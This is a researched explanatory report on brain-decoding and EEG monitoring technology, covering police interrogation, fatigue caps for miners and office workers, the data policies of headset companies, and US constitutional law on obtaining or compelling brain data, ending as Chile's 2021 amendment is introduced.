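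The EEG equipment that police own today could not turn a suspect's thoughts into text. EEG-to-text systems have produced much the same output from random noise as from brain recordings. Meta's MEG decoder works out what a person is typing, and speech implants require surgery. The remaining option is fMRI, which would produce a rough paraphrase.

Training time is less of an obstacle than it was, because the later Texas method needs only 70 minutes of silent films, less than a long P300 test. A suspect could still resist by moving or thinking about something else, as volunteers did. But officers might treat a failed reading, like a refusal to be scanned, as a sign of guilt.

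Suggestion is a harder problem, because the Texas decoder also recovers language that a person hears. If a detective asks, "Did you take the knife from the kitchen?", the decoder might paraphrase the question and print something about taking a knife from a kitchen. The blood's response lasts several seconds, so the question would be hard to separate from whatever the suspect thought in reply. An innocent person who has faced the accusation for days will also go over it silently, picture it and argue with it. Because the decoder often confuses pronouns and may lose the word "not", "he says I stabbed him" and "I did not stab him" could both come out as a statement that someone stabbed a man.

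The language model would then make the result look better than it is, because it can write a fluent sentence even from a poor signal, as Meta's system did. Background information would add to the danger. In the experiment by Jayalath and Parker Jones, accuracy improved when they gave the language model the context of a patient's request. A detective who gave it the context of a murder suspect's account would push unclear signals towards a confession in the same way.

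Even without a decoder, people have treated brain tests as confessions. In October 2026 police in the Indian state of Kerala announced that brain mapping, the popular name for such tests, had helped them catch a murder suspect for the first time. The headline of Mathrubhumi's *തലച്ചോറ് പറഞ്ഞു, 'അതേ ഞാനാണ് കൊന്നത്'* (2026) translates as "The brain said, 'Yes, I am the one who killed'". At most, software had flagged the suspect's responses to material an examiner had prepared. Eight days later Mathrubhumi reported that he had denied the killing under questioning and blamed the man who brought the complaint. The police also had DNA and biomechanical evidence, according to Manorama News (2026), so the case against him may be sound even if the brain test is unreliable. A decoder would make this misreading easier, because it would produce a complete sentence to quote.

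The case for using a decoder to find leads is stronger. If it suggests where a weapon is, officers can check, and even a decoder that is usually wrong might be worth using if searches take little effort. Today's systems are badly suited to this, because the Texas decoder loses the names of people and places. Ranking a short list of possible sites would be closer to what decoders can do, but this would be another recognition test, with the same risk that the suspect responds to a site because a detective has already mentioned it.

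A brain test can also affect a case through people's reactions to it. In 1999 Farwell tested J. B. Grinder, the main suspect in a 15-year-old murder in Missouri, and reported that Grinder knew details of the crime. Grinder then pleaded guilty. In 2000 Farwell tested Terry Harrington, who had spent more than 20 years in an Iowa prison for murder, and reported that Harrington did not know details of the crime. When Farwell showed this result to the main prosecution witness, the witness admitted lying. Iowa's highest court later freed Harrington because the police had violated his rights, but it did not decide whether the test was reliable.

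Both outcomes may have been just, but they do not show that the test was accurate. People may have been swayed by the results because they believed them. Lokaneeta, who interviewed police and forensic psychologists in five Indian cities, argues that forensic laboratories have become another place to obtain confessions, partly through the fear that the machines create. A decoder that did not work could still frighten suspects into confessing, including innocent suspects who believed in it.

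Anyone proposing to use a decoder on a suspect could first test it on an officer who was abroad at the time of the crime, using the same questions and the same instructions to the language model. If the officer's brain recording also produced a confession, the words would be coming from the questions or the language model. Even a decoder that passed this test would not be a lie detector, because a perfect transcript of someone's inner speech would include their false memories, their rehearsed alibi and the accusations they had just heard.

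## Brain monitoring of workers and the data held by headset companies

A mine-truck driver may wear an EEG headset on every shift, whereas a suspect in India or Dubai wears one for a few hours at most. Workplace software estimates the wearer's state, usually fatigue or focus, rather than trying to detect memories or words. The worker sees the estimate as a number, and a supervisor may see it too.

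### Fatigue caps for drivers and miners

The best-documented product is SmartCap, an Australian headband that weighs 44 grams and clips into a baseball cap or hard hat. *Smart digital systems for improving workers’ safety and health*, a case study by the European Union's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), describes the band without naming it. *EU OSHA Case Study* (2025), by Wenco, the mining-technology company that now owns SmartCap, confirms that the band is SmartCap. A display in the cab shows the driver's fatigue level. If the level stays at 4 for two minutes, the system alerts the employer, whose rules may require the driver to pull over.

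In 2012 one mine made the band compulsory for the operators of 83 haul trucks and sent the alarms to a central control room. The mining company Anglo American provided two test sites and A$2 million for trials, according to CRC Association's *Thinking caps save drowsy drivers*. The National Mining Association, a US trade body, describes a pilot with truck drivers at Barrick Gold's Cortez mine in Nevada. The band is still on sale, and Wenco (2026) advertises it for trucks, cranes, drills and control rooms.

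The number of companies using the band is less certain. *Your Brain Clocks In* (Gelman, 2026) repeats a figure of more than 5,000 from a 2023 book by Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University. The figure does not show how many companies still use the band or require workers to wear it. Claims about the band's benefits come largely from the vendor. EU-OSHA writes that fatigue incidents at the 2012 mine fell almost to zero, but it does not define an incident or compare these trucks with trucks whose drivers wore no band.

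### Earbuds and headphones for office staff

The headset maker Emotiv has developed earbuds that detect when the wearer's attention drops and suggest a break. Crawford (2026), in an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu, describes tests in which the system tracked office workers' attention and mental strain through the day. The original plan was to anonymize the data or show them only to the employee, but Crawford doubts this will last. Emotiv's chief executive, Tan Le, whose company stands to benefit, has predicted that brain tracking at work will be fairly common within five years.

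Similar products are on sale to the public, so employers can buy them too. *Brain-sensing headphones know when your focus starts to drift* (White, 2026) describes a pair of Neurable headphones that uses 12 EEG sensors to score focus and fatigue. There is much less evidence that employers require these products than that they require fatigue caps. Emotiv markets its headsets for "workplace wellness", among other uses, but this marketing does not show how many staff wear them or who sees their scores.

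### The Chinese reports of 2018

Reports of broader monitoring in China go back to a 2018 South China Morning Post article, *‘Forget the Facebook leak’*, which describes production-line workers at Hangzhou Zhongheng Electric wearing EEG caps. The company said the caps helped it adjust breaks and the pace of work. Researchers at Ningbo University had introduced a government-funded system, Neuro Cap, in more than a dozen factories and businesses. Jin Jia, one of the researchers, said that when the system flagged a worker as highly emotional, the manager asked that person to take the day off or move to a less critical post.

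The article is reasonable evidence that some employers used the caps, because managers and researchers described the projects openly, but it is weaker evidence for the results they claimed. An official at the power company State Grid Zhejiang credited its programme with about 2 billion yuan ($315 million) in extra profit since 2014, then refused to give details. That is 50,000 yuan for each of its roughly 40,000 employees, and the company's profits depend on much besides their emotions. The Shanghai firm Deayea said that drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line regularly wore its caps, and its website claimed more than 90% accuracy in measuring fatigue and loss of attention. MIT Technology Review's *With brain-scanning hats, China signals it has no interest in workers’ privacy* doubted both the profits and the technology, since the relationship between scalp EEG and emotion is unclear.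 These reports date from 2018, so they don't show whether any of the programmes are still running.

A more alarming claim has even less evidence to support it. In The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*, Farahany mentions reports that Chinese workers were shown communist messages while wearing compulsory headsets so that the state could collect evidence of negative reactions. She does not identify the reports or name an employer.

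### From brain rhythms to a score

An EEG signal is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Software takes a few seconds of it and calculates the power, or strength, in each frequency band. Slow theta waves, at roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second, tend to strengthen as people tire. Bitbrain, another headset maker, treats them as the main marker of mental fatigue and alpha waves, at about 8 to 13 cycles, as a secondary one. Faster beta waves change less. One simple index combines all three:

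fatigue index = (theta power + alpha power) / beta power

If a rested driver has a theta power of 6, an alpha power of 6 and a beta power of 8, the index is (6 + 6)/8, or 1.5. Late in a night shift, the values might be 10, 8 and 6, which doubles the index to 3. Inverting the fraction gives a crude focus score. Companies use more elaborate methods and keep the details private, but their systems also have to convert a pattern of rhythms into a level of fatigue or focus.

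SmartCap analyzes 12 seconds of signal at a time and updates the result every second. Its scale runs from 1, for extreme alertness, to 5, for involuntary sleep, but the display omits both ends. SmartCap's *Fatigue Levels An Inside Look* calls the numbers arbitrary. A step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same change as a step from 3 to 4, so average levels are not a sound basis for ranking drivers.

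Jaw muscles produce electrical activity that overlaps with beta waves, so chewing raises the index's denominator and can make a tired driver look alert. Normal brain rhythms also differ between people. If one driver has an index of 1.5 when rested and another has 2.5, an alarm set at 2 will flag the second driver all day. Recording each person's baseline when they are known to be rested would reduce this problem, but SmartCap's makers present its scale as meaning the same thing for everyone.

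Focus scores are harder to validate than fatigue scores. A researcher can count how often a sleepy person fails to respond to a signal, but ordinary office work has no equally clear test of attention. Even a correct focus score would not show what the person was focusing on, so an employee worrying intently about a sick child might score as well as one absorbed in a spreadsheet.

### How often the alarms are wrong

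A sleep laboratory at the University of Chile did the most informative outside assessment of SmartCap, for a mine owned by the copper company Codelco. *SmartCap Validation* (Bongers, 2015) is a translation of the assessment, released on behalf of EdanSafe, the company then behind the product. Fifteen volunteers, some short of sleep, wore the band and a medical EEG together for 20 minutes while they watched a screen for a cross that turned green. The two signals matched well. Across 17 laboratory recordings, SmartCap's fatigue levels were also higher in the evening than in the morning, as expected.

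Results for individuals were less consistent. Similar signs of drifting towards sleep did not always produce similar SmartCap levels. Two miners on night shifts had very different proportions of high scores, and the researchers could not tell whether one was less fit to work or just had different brain rhythms.

The Chilean team also used data from an earlier test at Monash University to work out how many alarms might be false. They defined a dangerous lapse as four or more missed responses in a row, which meant at least 12 seconds without an answer. Such lapses made up 6.25% of the data. The last column below applies the same error rates to a shift in which lapses make up only 1%.

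| Alarm setting | Lapses detected | False alarms when there was no lapse | Share of alarms that were false | Share if lapses were 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 100% | 26% | 80% | 96% |
| Less sensitive | 95% | 18% | 74% | 95% |

These figures do not apply directly to the product in use, because the test averaged SmartCap's readings over a minute and included a sleep level that drivers never see. An alarm without a lapse may also be a correct warning that one is likely soon. Still, the calculation shows why a headline accuracy figure can mislead. Bitbrain cites accuracy of up to 98.5% for EEG fatigue detection, but if lapses fill 1% of a shift, a device that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time.

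In his covering letter, Bongers mentioned only the good signal and the expected daily pattern. The report itself warned that facial muscles disturb the recording, and that chewing gum does so continuously. At two mining companies, the band failed to produce a valid reading up to a fifth of the time. The mine data showed more fatigue at night, which supports using group averages to plan rosters. But the researchers had no separate measure of how sleepy the miners were, so they could not check whether any particular alarm was right.

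Bongers later acknowledged in *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies* that controlled studies of fatigue monitoring devices were rarely independent, and that no standard method existed for validating the devices in the field.

### Preventing accidents and punishing workers

The case for monitoring is strongest in jobs where falling asleep can kill someone. CRC Association says loaded mining vehicles may weigh up to 500 tonnes, and EU-OSHA cites an insurer's estimate that fatigue raises accident risk by about 62%. Wenco argues that EEG can warn a driver earlier than a camera can and that cameras work poorly in slow vehicles.

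A device can be useful here even if most of its alarms are false. If 19 out of 20 are wrong and each alarm leads to a ten-minute break, the employer loses a little over three hours of work for each correct warning. That may be worthwhile if the warning prevents a fatal crash. But drivers may start to ignore alarms that are usually wrong, a risk that EU-OSHA also raises. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Workplace wearables* that a review of 60 studies found little evidence of sustained reductions in accidents. The review covered many kinds of sensor, so it does not settle whether EEG devices reduce accidents.

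A false alarm does more harm if it leads to a warning letter instead of a break. The same people may also be flagged wrongly again and again. If a driver's normal brain rhythms resemble someone else's tired ones, false alarms will recur on every shift, and months of records will make the case against that driver look stronger. EU-OSHA reports that between 4% and 7% of a workforce typically account for 75% of risk events, and suggests that some of these people may have undiagnosed sleep apnoea. The Chilean results are also consistent with some of them simply having unusual EEGs. Only a separate test of sleep or alertness could distinguish between the two explanations.

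If sleep apnoea is causing a worker's fatigue alarms, the alarms may lead to treatment and prevent an accident. They may also alert the employer to a possible illness before the worker has seen a doctor. Removing names from the uploaded data does not prevent this, because SmartCap transmits the band's serial number with the wearer's fatigue level, and the employer can match that number to the wearer.

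Companies generally promise not to punish workers for their scores. An Anglo American manager told CRC Association that SmartCap "is not a disciplinary system". Digital Trends reports that drivers at coal mines in Australia's Hunter Valley received their own results, but had to discuss fatigue plans with supervisors if they showed dangerous signs. Workers still fear the rule will be "get tired and get fired", according to EU-OSHA. The developer encourages employers to put these promises in writing, which is sensible because the software does not enforce them.

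Consent offers workers limited protection when their employer controls their wages. Qiao Zhian, a professor of management psychology in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that employees are usually in too weak a position to refuse. At the 2012 mine, drivers had no formal choice. Some workers elsewhere have resisted by not wearing the band or wearing it incorrectly, but an employer could treat missing data as a sign that the worker is hiding something.

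Gelman, who writes about workers' compensation, expects headset records to become evidence after injuries. An employer might use a low alertness score to argue that a worker negligently caused a fall, although nobody validated the headset's alarm threshold for that purpose. The same records could help a worker prove that exhausting shifts caused an illness, but the worker may struggle to obtain them because the headset company holds them and usually has no contract with the worker.

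### What 30 headset companies reserved the right to do

People who buy their own headsets often cannot find out what the seller may do with the recordings. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024), written for the Neurorights Foundation, identified 30 companies that sold brain-recording devices directly to consumers. It excluded medical devices, products sold only to businesses, and devices that stimulate the brain without recording it. Two researchers separately coded each company's privacy policies and user agreements, and a third helped settle disagreements. The team also wrote to every company up to three times, and 11 replied.

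| Finding | Companies out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Appeared to have access to neural data, without meaningful limits | 29 |
| Could share personal information with third parties in some circumstances | 20 |
| Ruled out sharing | 1 |
| Left sharing unclear | 9 |
| Implied that they sold data | 2 |
| Stated that they did not sell data | 4 |
| Did not explicitly mention sale | 24 |
| Explicitly gave users a right to delete data | 14 |
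| Mentioned encryption | 6 |

Only 13 companies mentioned neural data explicitly, so a customer could not always tell whether "personal information" included EEG recordings. Eight had no published policy that covered the device. Twelve warned that customers' data might pass to a new owner of the business, who could have quite different plans for the recordings.

The review examined companies' written policies, not their practices. Its finding on sharing is strong, but its finding on sale is often overstated. Yuste (2025), an author of the review, writes in *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns* that most of the companies allowed the sale of data to unspecified third parties, but 24 policies did not mention sale. A policy that omits sale gives customers no assurance that their data won't be sold, but the omission is not evidence that anyone sold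 it.

The results also apply only partly to the workplace, because the review excluded business products such as SmartCap. It did include Neurable and Emotiv, the company that Chile's Supreme Court ordered in 2023 to delete a user's brain data. The 30 companies reviewed may not be typical of the whole industry, which has changed since the review. The Centre for Future Generations' *Promise and peril* counted 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 a decade earlier.

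### Reanalysing old recordings

When someone agrees to a focus score, the EEG recorded for it may later be used in tests that do not yet exist. A company that keeps the original EEG can train a new model on other people's recordings, labelled with a diagnosis or a mental state, and then run that model on the stored EEG. The wearer does not have to put the headset on again or know about the new test. Genser and colleagues give the example of reprocessing attention data to diagnose brain disease, if the data quality is good enough. Doctors already use abnormal EEG patterns to detect epilepsy.

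Companies often have more data than their products need. Genser and colleagues estimate that a typical device compresses a recording to about a hundredth of its size before uploading it, and may need only a hundredth of the compressed data to function. Storage is also cheap. The test version of SmartCap produced two channels of data, each at 256 samples a second. At two bytes a sample, a 12-hour shift would take up about 44 megabytes, and 200 shifts about 9 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

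Better software cannot recover data that the device did not record or the company did not keep. A headband with two channels on the forehead misses much of the activity that a laboratory cap picks up, and strong compression may remove details that a later model would need. A saved fatigue score contains even less information. Years of scores could suggest a sleep disorder, but no future decoder could turn them into sentences. EU-OSHA's description indicates that SmartCap normally uploads only scores, whereas Gelman assumes that vendors hold the raw signal. Whether a company holds scores or the raw signal matters more for a worker than whether the file carries a name.

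Even raw EEG recordings would be hard to turn into words. A year of recordings from work shifts, paired with keyboard logs, would provide far more training data than most EEG experiments, but the signal would still be weak. Deleting raw EEG once the software has calculated the score is prudent because nobody knows what could later be inferred from it.

### Which misuse is realistic now

The most realistic misuse is an employer treating a rough score as a fact about a worker. The equipment already exists, and Wenco advertises a single screen that shows fatigue, alertness and productivity. Its customers can match an operator's alertness with a machine's output and downtime. The comparison could show that a roster is exhausting everyone, or help a manager single out individuals for criticism. Wenco's *Actionable Insights* says that SmartCap collects location data on public roads as well as at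 the mine and can identify fatigue on regular commutes, so monitoring may continue after a shift ends.

Employers could also realistically use scores to move people between jobs, as Jin described managers doing in 2018, or guess from repeated alarms that a worker has a sleep disorder. Office employers could use focus scores in the same way, and even inaccurate scores could harm staff if managers believed them. Some legislators have started to respond. The EU restricts emotion recognition at work, and California adopted limits on workplace AI that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

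Yuste's warning that headset companies could pass data to employers for hiring decisions is plausible because many policies leave room for sharing, but the practice has not been documented. In one of Farahany's examples, which Gelman recounts, a manager offers a 2% pay rise while the employee's earbuds reveal that she is satisfied with it. In another, an employer measures how a worker reacts to a picture of the boss. This would resemble a P300 test, and according to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, such EEG responses could reveal how a person's attention and decisions relate to a stimulus. But a strong response to the boss's face could reflect fear, affection or surprise, so the result would be unreliable, though a manager might still use it to justify a prejudice.

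Current headsets cannot realistically read employees' unspoken words. Yuste writes that several studies, including one by Meta, have decoded language effectively with EEG caps, and that companies could collect people's inner monologue. But Meta's EEG decoder got most characters wrong even when people were typing. For now, employees are far more likely to lose their jobs because of a fatigue score than because of a decoded thought.

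## Police access to recorded brain data, and whether a brain test can be compelled

Police may also be interested in the brain recordings that headset companies, employers and clinics keep. Officers could demand the recordings from whoever holds them, or ask a court to order a person to undergo a new scan. In the United States, demanding existing recordings is much easier, legally and technically.

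### Warrants, subpoenas and data that companies hold

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant to search a home or a phone. A judge should issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what the police may search and what they are looking for. A subpoena, which orders someone to hand over documents or data, is easier to get because prosecutors can usually obtain one through a grand jury without showing probable cause. The recipient can ask a judge to cancel it.

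Whether police need a warrant for data that a company holds has long depended on the third-party doctrine. Under this doctrine, as stated in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), people have "no legitimate expectation of privacy" in information they voluntarily give to others (quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). On that view, a customer whose headset uploads EEG to its maker has given up constitutional protection for the recording. Roth reached this conclusion about commercial brain data in *Neurosearches* (2024).

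The U.S. Supreme Court weakened this doctrine in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been within 150 metres of it, which led them to Okello Chatrie. The government argued that he had lost any claim to privacy by letting Google record his location. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining even about two hours of this data was a search. The majority reasoned that location records reveal far more than the phone numbers and bank records the old doctrine covered, and that people who switch on a phone feature are not really sharing their data in the normal sense of wanting someone else to see or use it.

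In *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) draw a two-part test from this reasoning. Under this test, the Fourth Amendment protects data held by a company if the data are highly sensitive and the customer did not hand them over for the company's own use. Raw EEG should pass the first part, since it can contain signs of illness. The second part is less certain. A person who uploads EEG to get a sleep score wants the company to analyse it, but probably only as a service, much as phone users let Google process their location. A mine-truck driver's fatigue level is harder to protect, because the purpose of the cap is to show it to the employer.

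A prosecutor could also argue that few people need an EEG headset, whereas almost everyone needs a phone. Some courts have applied the third-party doctrine even to revealing data. The lawyer William Fallon cites a 2025 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That decision came before *Chatrie*, which "casts serious doubt" on the doctrine for digital information, according to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026). A court today would probably require a warrant for raw EEG, though none has yet held that police need one.

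If the Fourth Amendment does apply, police could not avoid it by asking for only ten minutes of EEG or by arguing that the signal is noisy, because the *Chatrie* majority held that protection does not depend on the quality or quantity of what the police obtain. The company's terms may matter more, because Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, would ask whether the data belong to the customer. National Law Review's *Chatrie + the Shrinking Third-Party Doctrine* (2026) concludes that privacy policies and terms of service could therefore affect customers' constitutional rights. A headset company that claims ownership of its customers' recordings might weaken their protection against the police as well as against the company.

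Police can also get around the warrant requirement. Laperruque and Ringrose report that police and intelligence agencies buy sensitive data from brokers instead of going to a judge, a practice that *Chatrie* did not directly address. The Fourth Amendment also does not stop a company from volunteering data. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an advisory by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not cover a company that sells headsets directly to consumers with no healthcare provider or insurer involved. The advisory adds that labelling a focus score "not a medical diagnosis" does not prevent a court from subpoenaing it, for example in a custody dispute.

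### The pacemaker case

The nearest precedent involves heart data from a pacemaker. In September 2016 a fire broke out at Ross Compton's house in Middletown, Ohio. He told police that when he saw it, he packed some belongings, threw them out of a window and carried them to his car. Detectives noticed inconsistencies in his statements and obtained a warrant for his pacemaker data. The data included his heart rate, heart rhythms and the demand on the device around the time of the fire, according to Fire Law Blog's *Pacemaker Data Admissible in Ohio Arson Prosecution* (2017). A cardiologist reviewed the data and concluded that, given Compton's medical condition, his account was "highly improbable". Prosecutors charged him with aggravated arson and insurance fraud.

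Police collected Compton's pacemaker data at a hospital. According to the defence motion quoted in Journal-News' *Defense wants Middletown man's pacemaker evidence tossed in arson case*, officers held him there for more than four hours, took his phone and did not let him seek a lawyer. In July 2017 Judge Charles Pater rejected the constitutional objection and allowed the evidence. Compton's new lawyers later asked Pater to reconsider, this time arguing that doctor-patient confidentiality protected the data.

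The ruling has limited force as a precedent. It came from a single trial judge, who did not have to decide whether the police needed a warrant because they had one. The Outline's *Prosecutors will be able to use a man's pacemaker data against him* reports that the prosecutor told the court he could find no earlier warrant for pacemaker data.

The case shows how police could use brain data without decoding thoughts. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions earbuds with EEG sensors, launched in February 2026, that play sounds to deepen sleep. If a suspect claims he slept through the night of a crime, the log from his earbuds might show that he was awake at 2 a.m. After a fatal mine accident, investigators could ask for the driver's fatigue record. Such evidence would need as much scrutiny as the cardiologist's opinion, and perhaps more, because doctors have long experience of interpreting heart rate,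 whereas SmartCap's fatigue levels varied between people in ways that its evaluators could not explain.

Police do not appear to have obtained recordings from a consumer EEG headset in any publicly documented case. Roth wrote in 2024 that no court had considered a warrant request to use neurotechnology in an investigation. Slides from the law firm Cooley (2025) list police uses of brain data as "hypothetical/potential", and UN officials speak of what governments could do with headset data. The absence of known cases is only moderately reassuring, because demands to companies are often secret and a suspect who pleads guilty may never challenge them in open court.

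### Is a brain scan more like a blood sample or an answer?

If no useful recording exists, police might ask a judge to order a scan, which raises a separate issue under the Fifth Amendment's protection against having to testify against oneself. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover a compelled blood test, because blood is physical evidence and not testimony. The Petrie-Flom Center (2013), a health law centre at Harvard, illustrates the distinction with a suspected bank robber, who has to stand in a line-up and give fingerprints but can refuse to answer the question "Did you rob the bank last week?"

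The Supreme Court has never decided which side of this line a compelled brain test falls on, as the law professor Emily Murphy, in *Can the Police Require a Brain Scan?*, points out. Part of the difficulty is that brain evidence varies so much. Roth sets out four categories that Nita Farahany proposed in 2012:

| Category | Familiar example | Possible evidence from the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Blood type, DNA | An injury that matches a victim's account of hitting her attacker |
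| Automatic | Breathing, blinking | An emotional reaction to a photograph of the victim |
| Memorialised | Emails, bank records | Recognition of a detail that police kept from the public |
| Uttered | A spoken answer | Words that a person says silently |

It is easy to compare a scan for an old injury with a blood test, or a decoded silent answer with a spoken one. Recognition, which the police tests in Dubai measure, is harder to classify because the suspect says nothing but the result is about what he knows.

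The argument for treating such evidence as testimony is based on what it reveals to the police. The legal scholar Dov Fox, whom the Petrie-Flom Center quotes, accepts that blood flow and brainwaves are physical, but argues that they carry "distinctly testimonial-like information about the content of a person's mind". He thinks compelled brain imaging would violate the Fifth Amendment by taking away people's control over their own thoughts. The *Schmerber* opinion gives this argument some support, because the Court remarked in passing that a lie detector test may really be aimed at obtaining testimony, even though it measures bodily reactions. India's Supreme Court took a similar view of brain tests in *Selvi*.

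Brennan-Marquez makes the opposing argument in *A Modest Defense of Mind Reading*. He holds that evidence counts as testimony only if it involves a "communicative act" by the suspect. Whether a device draws out such an act depends on the technology, and he thinks some mind-reading devices almost certainly would not. A person who sits passively while pictures flash on a screen is not trying to communicate anything, and the same could be said of a driver whose blood contains alcohol.

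Under this test, the Fifth Amendment would protect words that a paralysed person attempts to say through an implanted speech decoder, because they are plainly communication. Oddly, it might not protect inner speech that the person means to keep private, because that involves no attempt to communicate. A court could avoid this by treating a silent reply to a detective's question as an answer, but it would still have to decide whether to protect thoughts that the question merely set off. Fox's approach deals with this problem better, because it protects the content of the mind whether or not the person meant to reveal it. But almost any brain measurement reveals something about the mind, even tiredness, so judges would still have to decide which measurements to protect.

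A compelled scan would also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment. Roth assumes for the sake of argument that the Fifth Amendment is no obstacle, and concludes that compulsory searches for brain data could be constitutional. One difficulty is that a warrant has to specify what the police are looking for. Unlike a phone, which contains messages from before the search, a decoder records what the person thinks during it. Officers looking for a memory of one evening would also record the suspect's fear of prison and worries about his family.

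A nurse can take blood from someone who resists, but for now an fMRI decoder needs the person's cooperation, even if a judge orders the scan. Murphy notes that small movements are enough to ruin the images. This need for active help is a reason to treat decoding as closer to testimony.

Police avoid most of these problems when they use existing recordings. The Fifth Amendment applies only when the government compels a person to testify, and a suspect who wore a headset by choice was not compelled. An order for the recordings compels only the headset company. A court might therefore forbid police to decode a suspect's thoughts in a scanner but allow them to run the same kind of software on recordings he made himself.

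### Why a US court rejected fMRI lie detection

Evidence that police can lawfully obtain may still be too unreliable for a trial. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), the leading US decision on brain scans, the defendant, Lorne Semrau, wanted the jury to see his own scan results. He owned two companies that provided psychiatric care to nursing-home patients, and prosecutors accused him of healthcare fraud over his billing. He hired Steven Laken, whose company Cephos sold lie detection by fMRI. Laken's test indicated that Semrau was generally truthful when he said he had not intended to defraud anyone.

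Laken put the accuracy of his method at 86% to 97% on the basis of laboratory studies, according to Quimbee's *United States v. Semrau*. The trial judge excluded the evidence and a federal appeals court agreed, on two grounds that Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) identifies:

- Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires scientific testimony to be reliable. Nobody knew how often the test was wrong outside the laboratory, and there were no established standards for using it in real cases.
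- Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence if the danger of confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Jurors might have given a brain scan more weight than it deserved.

The missing error rate is the more important problem because laboratory volunteers, like those in the piggy-bank study of BEOS, have far less at stake than a real defendant. They also lie on a researcher's instructions, whereas Semrau was answering questions about his own past intentions.

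A month earlier, a Maryland judge had refused to admit an fMRI lie test, again offered by the defence, in the murder trial of Gary Smith. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* quotes his finding that the method had "not achieved general acceptance in the scientific community". Maryland used a different legal standard from the federal courts, so the fact that both courts excluded the evidence suggests that the problem was the science.

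The *Semrau* judges wrote that scientific advances might shift the balance under Rule 403 toward admitting such evidence. They did not address whether the government can compel a scan, because Semrau had volunteered. Prosecutors who wanted to use a decoder at trial would face the same question about real-world errors, and no one has measured how today's decoders perform on criminal suspects. The rules of evidence restrain detectives much less when they want only a lead.

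### Predicting future crime

Brain-based prediction estimates how likely someone is to offend in the future, usually to inform a decision about sentencing or parole, whereas the tests above are meant to reveal what a suspect remembers or thinks. In *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System*, a briefing for the Geneva Academy, Andrew (2025) suggests that brain-based assessments might improve parole decisions by giving an objective measure of rehabilitation. He also warns that findings about groups are hard to apply to individuals, and that brain imaging studies have underrepresented minorities.

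The best-known evidence comes from a 2013 study by Eyal Aharoni and colleagues of 96 men released from prison. The men had been scanned while doing a task that required them to hold back a habitual response. Those with relatively low activity in the anterior cingulate, a region involved in impulse control, had about twice the odds of rearrest within four years, after the researchers accounted for other risk factors.

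Doubled odds are less useful for an individual decision than they sound. Suppose there are 100 men in each group and half of those with high activity are rearrested, which is odds of 1 to 1. Doubling gives odds of 2 to 1 for the low-activity group, or about 67 men rearrested. A parole board that detained the low-activity group and released the other would wrongly detain 33 men and release 50 who would be rearrested. Its predictions would be right for 117 of the 200 men, the same number as if it had assumed that everyone would be rearrested.

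In this example, the scan sorts men into groups with different average risks, so it might improve predictions based on cheaper information such as age and criminal record. A single study of 96 people cannot establish how much it would improve them elsewhere. Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of crime, because it depends partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. A scan that predicts rearrest well could partly reflect bias in policing.

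### The INTERPOL and UN study

Police may soon get international guidance on all these uses. INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) are preparing a "technology assessment" for law enforcement and criminal justice officials. In their call for contributions, they ask for definitions of terms such as neural data, and for information on current and potential police uses, practical obstacles, criminal misuse of the technology, legal grey areas, and lessons from other police technologies.

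The consultation closed on 10 November 2025. INTERPOL planned to present the final version at a UN crime congress in Abu Dhabi in April 2026, but it does not appear to be public as of early December 2026. The project's stated aims include exploring "opportunities for the responsible use of neurotechnology in law enforcement" and assessing the risks. Pirate Parties International's *Reflections from the 34th Commission on Crime Prevention and Criminal Justice*, written after a representative attended an event held by the two organisations, raises the concern that overzealous institutions will use such tools against civil liberties. Until the assessment is published, it is unclear whether it will treat unvalidated tests as an opportunity or a risk.

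### Which uses are feasible today

The ranking below puts first what US police could most easily do now and get usable information from.

| Rank | Use | What police would get | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Demanding stored scores, sleep logs or the text from a speech implant | Times, states, or words the user meant to say | Probably a warrant |
| 2 | Scanning cooperative prisoners to predict reoffending | A weak estimate of risk | Poor accuracy for individuals |
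| 3 | Compelling a recognition or lie-detection test | A disputed sign of knowledge or deceit | Unsettled law, resistance and unknown error rates |
| 4 | Compelling someone to undergo fMRI decoding | At best, a rough paraphrase | The same, plus the need for long cooperation |
| 5 | Decoding private thoughts from stored headset EEG | Nothing reliable | The signal is too weak |

Prediction ranks above compelled testing because prisoners who hope for parole have a strong reason to lie still during a scan, though that hope also makes their consent doubtful. Police in India and Dubai already have equipment for recognition tests, so court-ordered testing could begin quickly in a country where the law allowed it.

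The last use could move up the table fastest, because only a weak signal and a probable warrant requirement now limit it.

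## Chile's constitutional amendment and the Emotiv ruling

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity. American judges, by contrast, have to apply constitutional rights that are much older than EEG headsets. In 2023 Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment to a consumer headset and ordered the seller, Emotiv, to delete one customer's recordings. But much of the ruling rests on older law, and the amendment leaves the detailed rules to Chile's Congress, which has been slow to write them.

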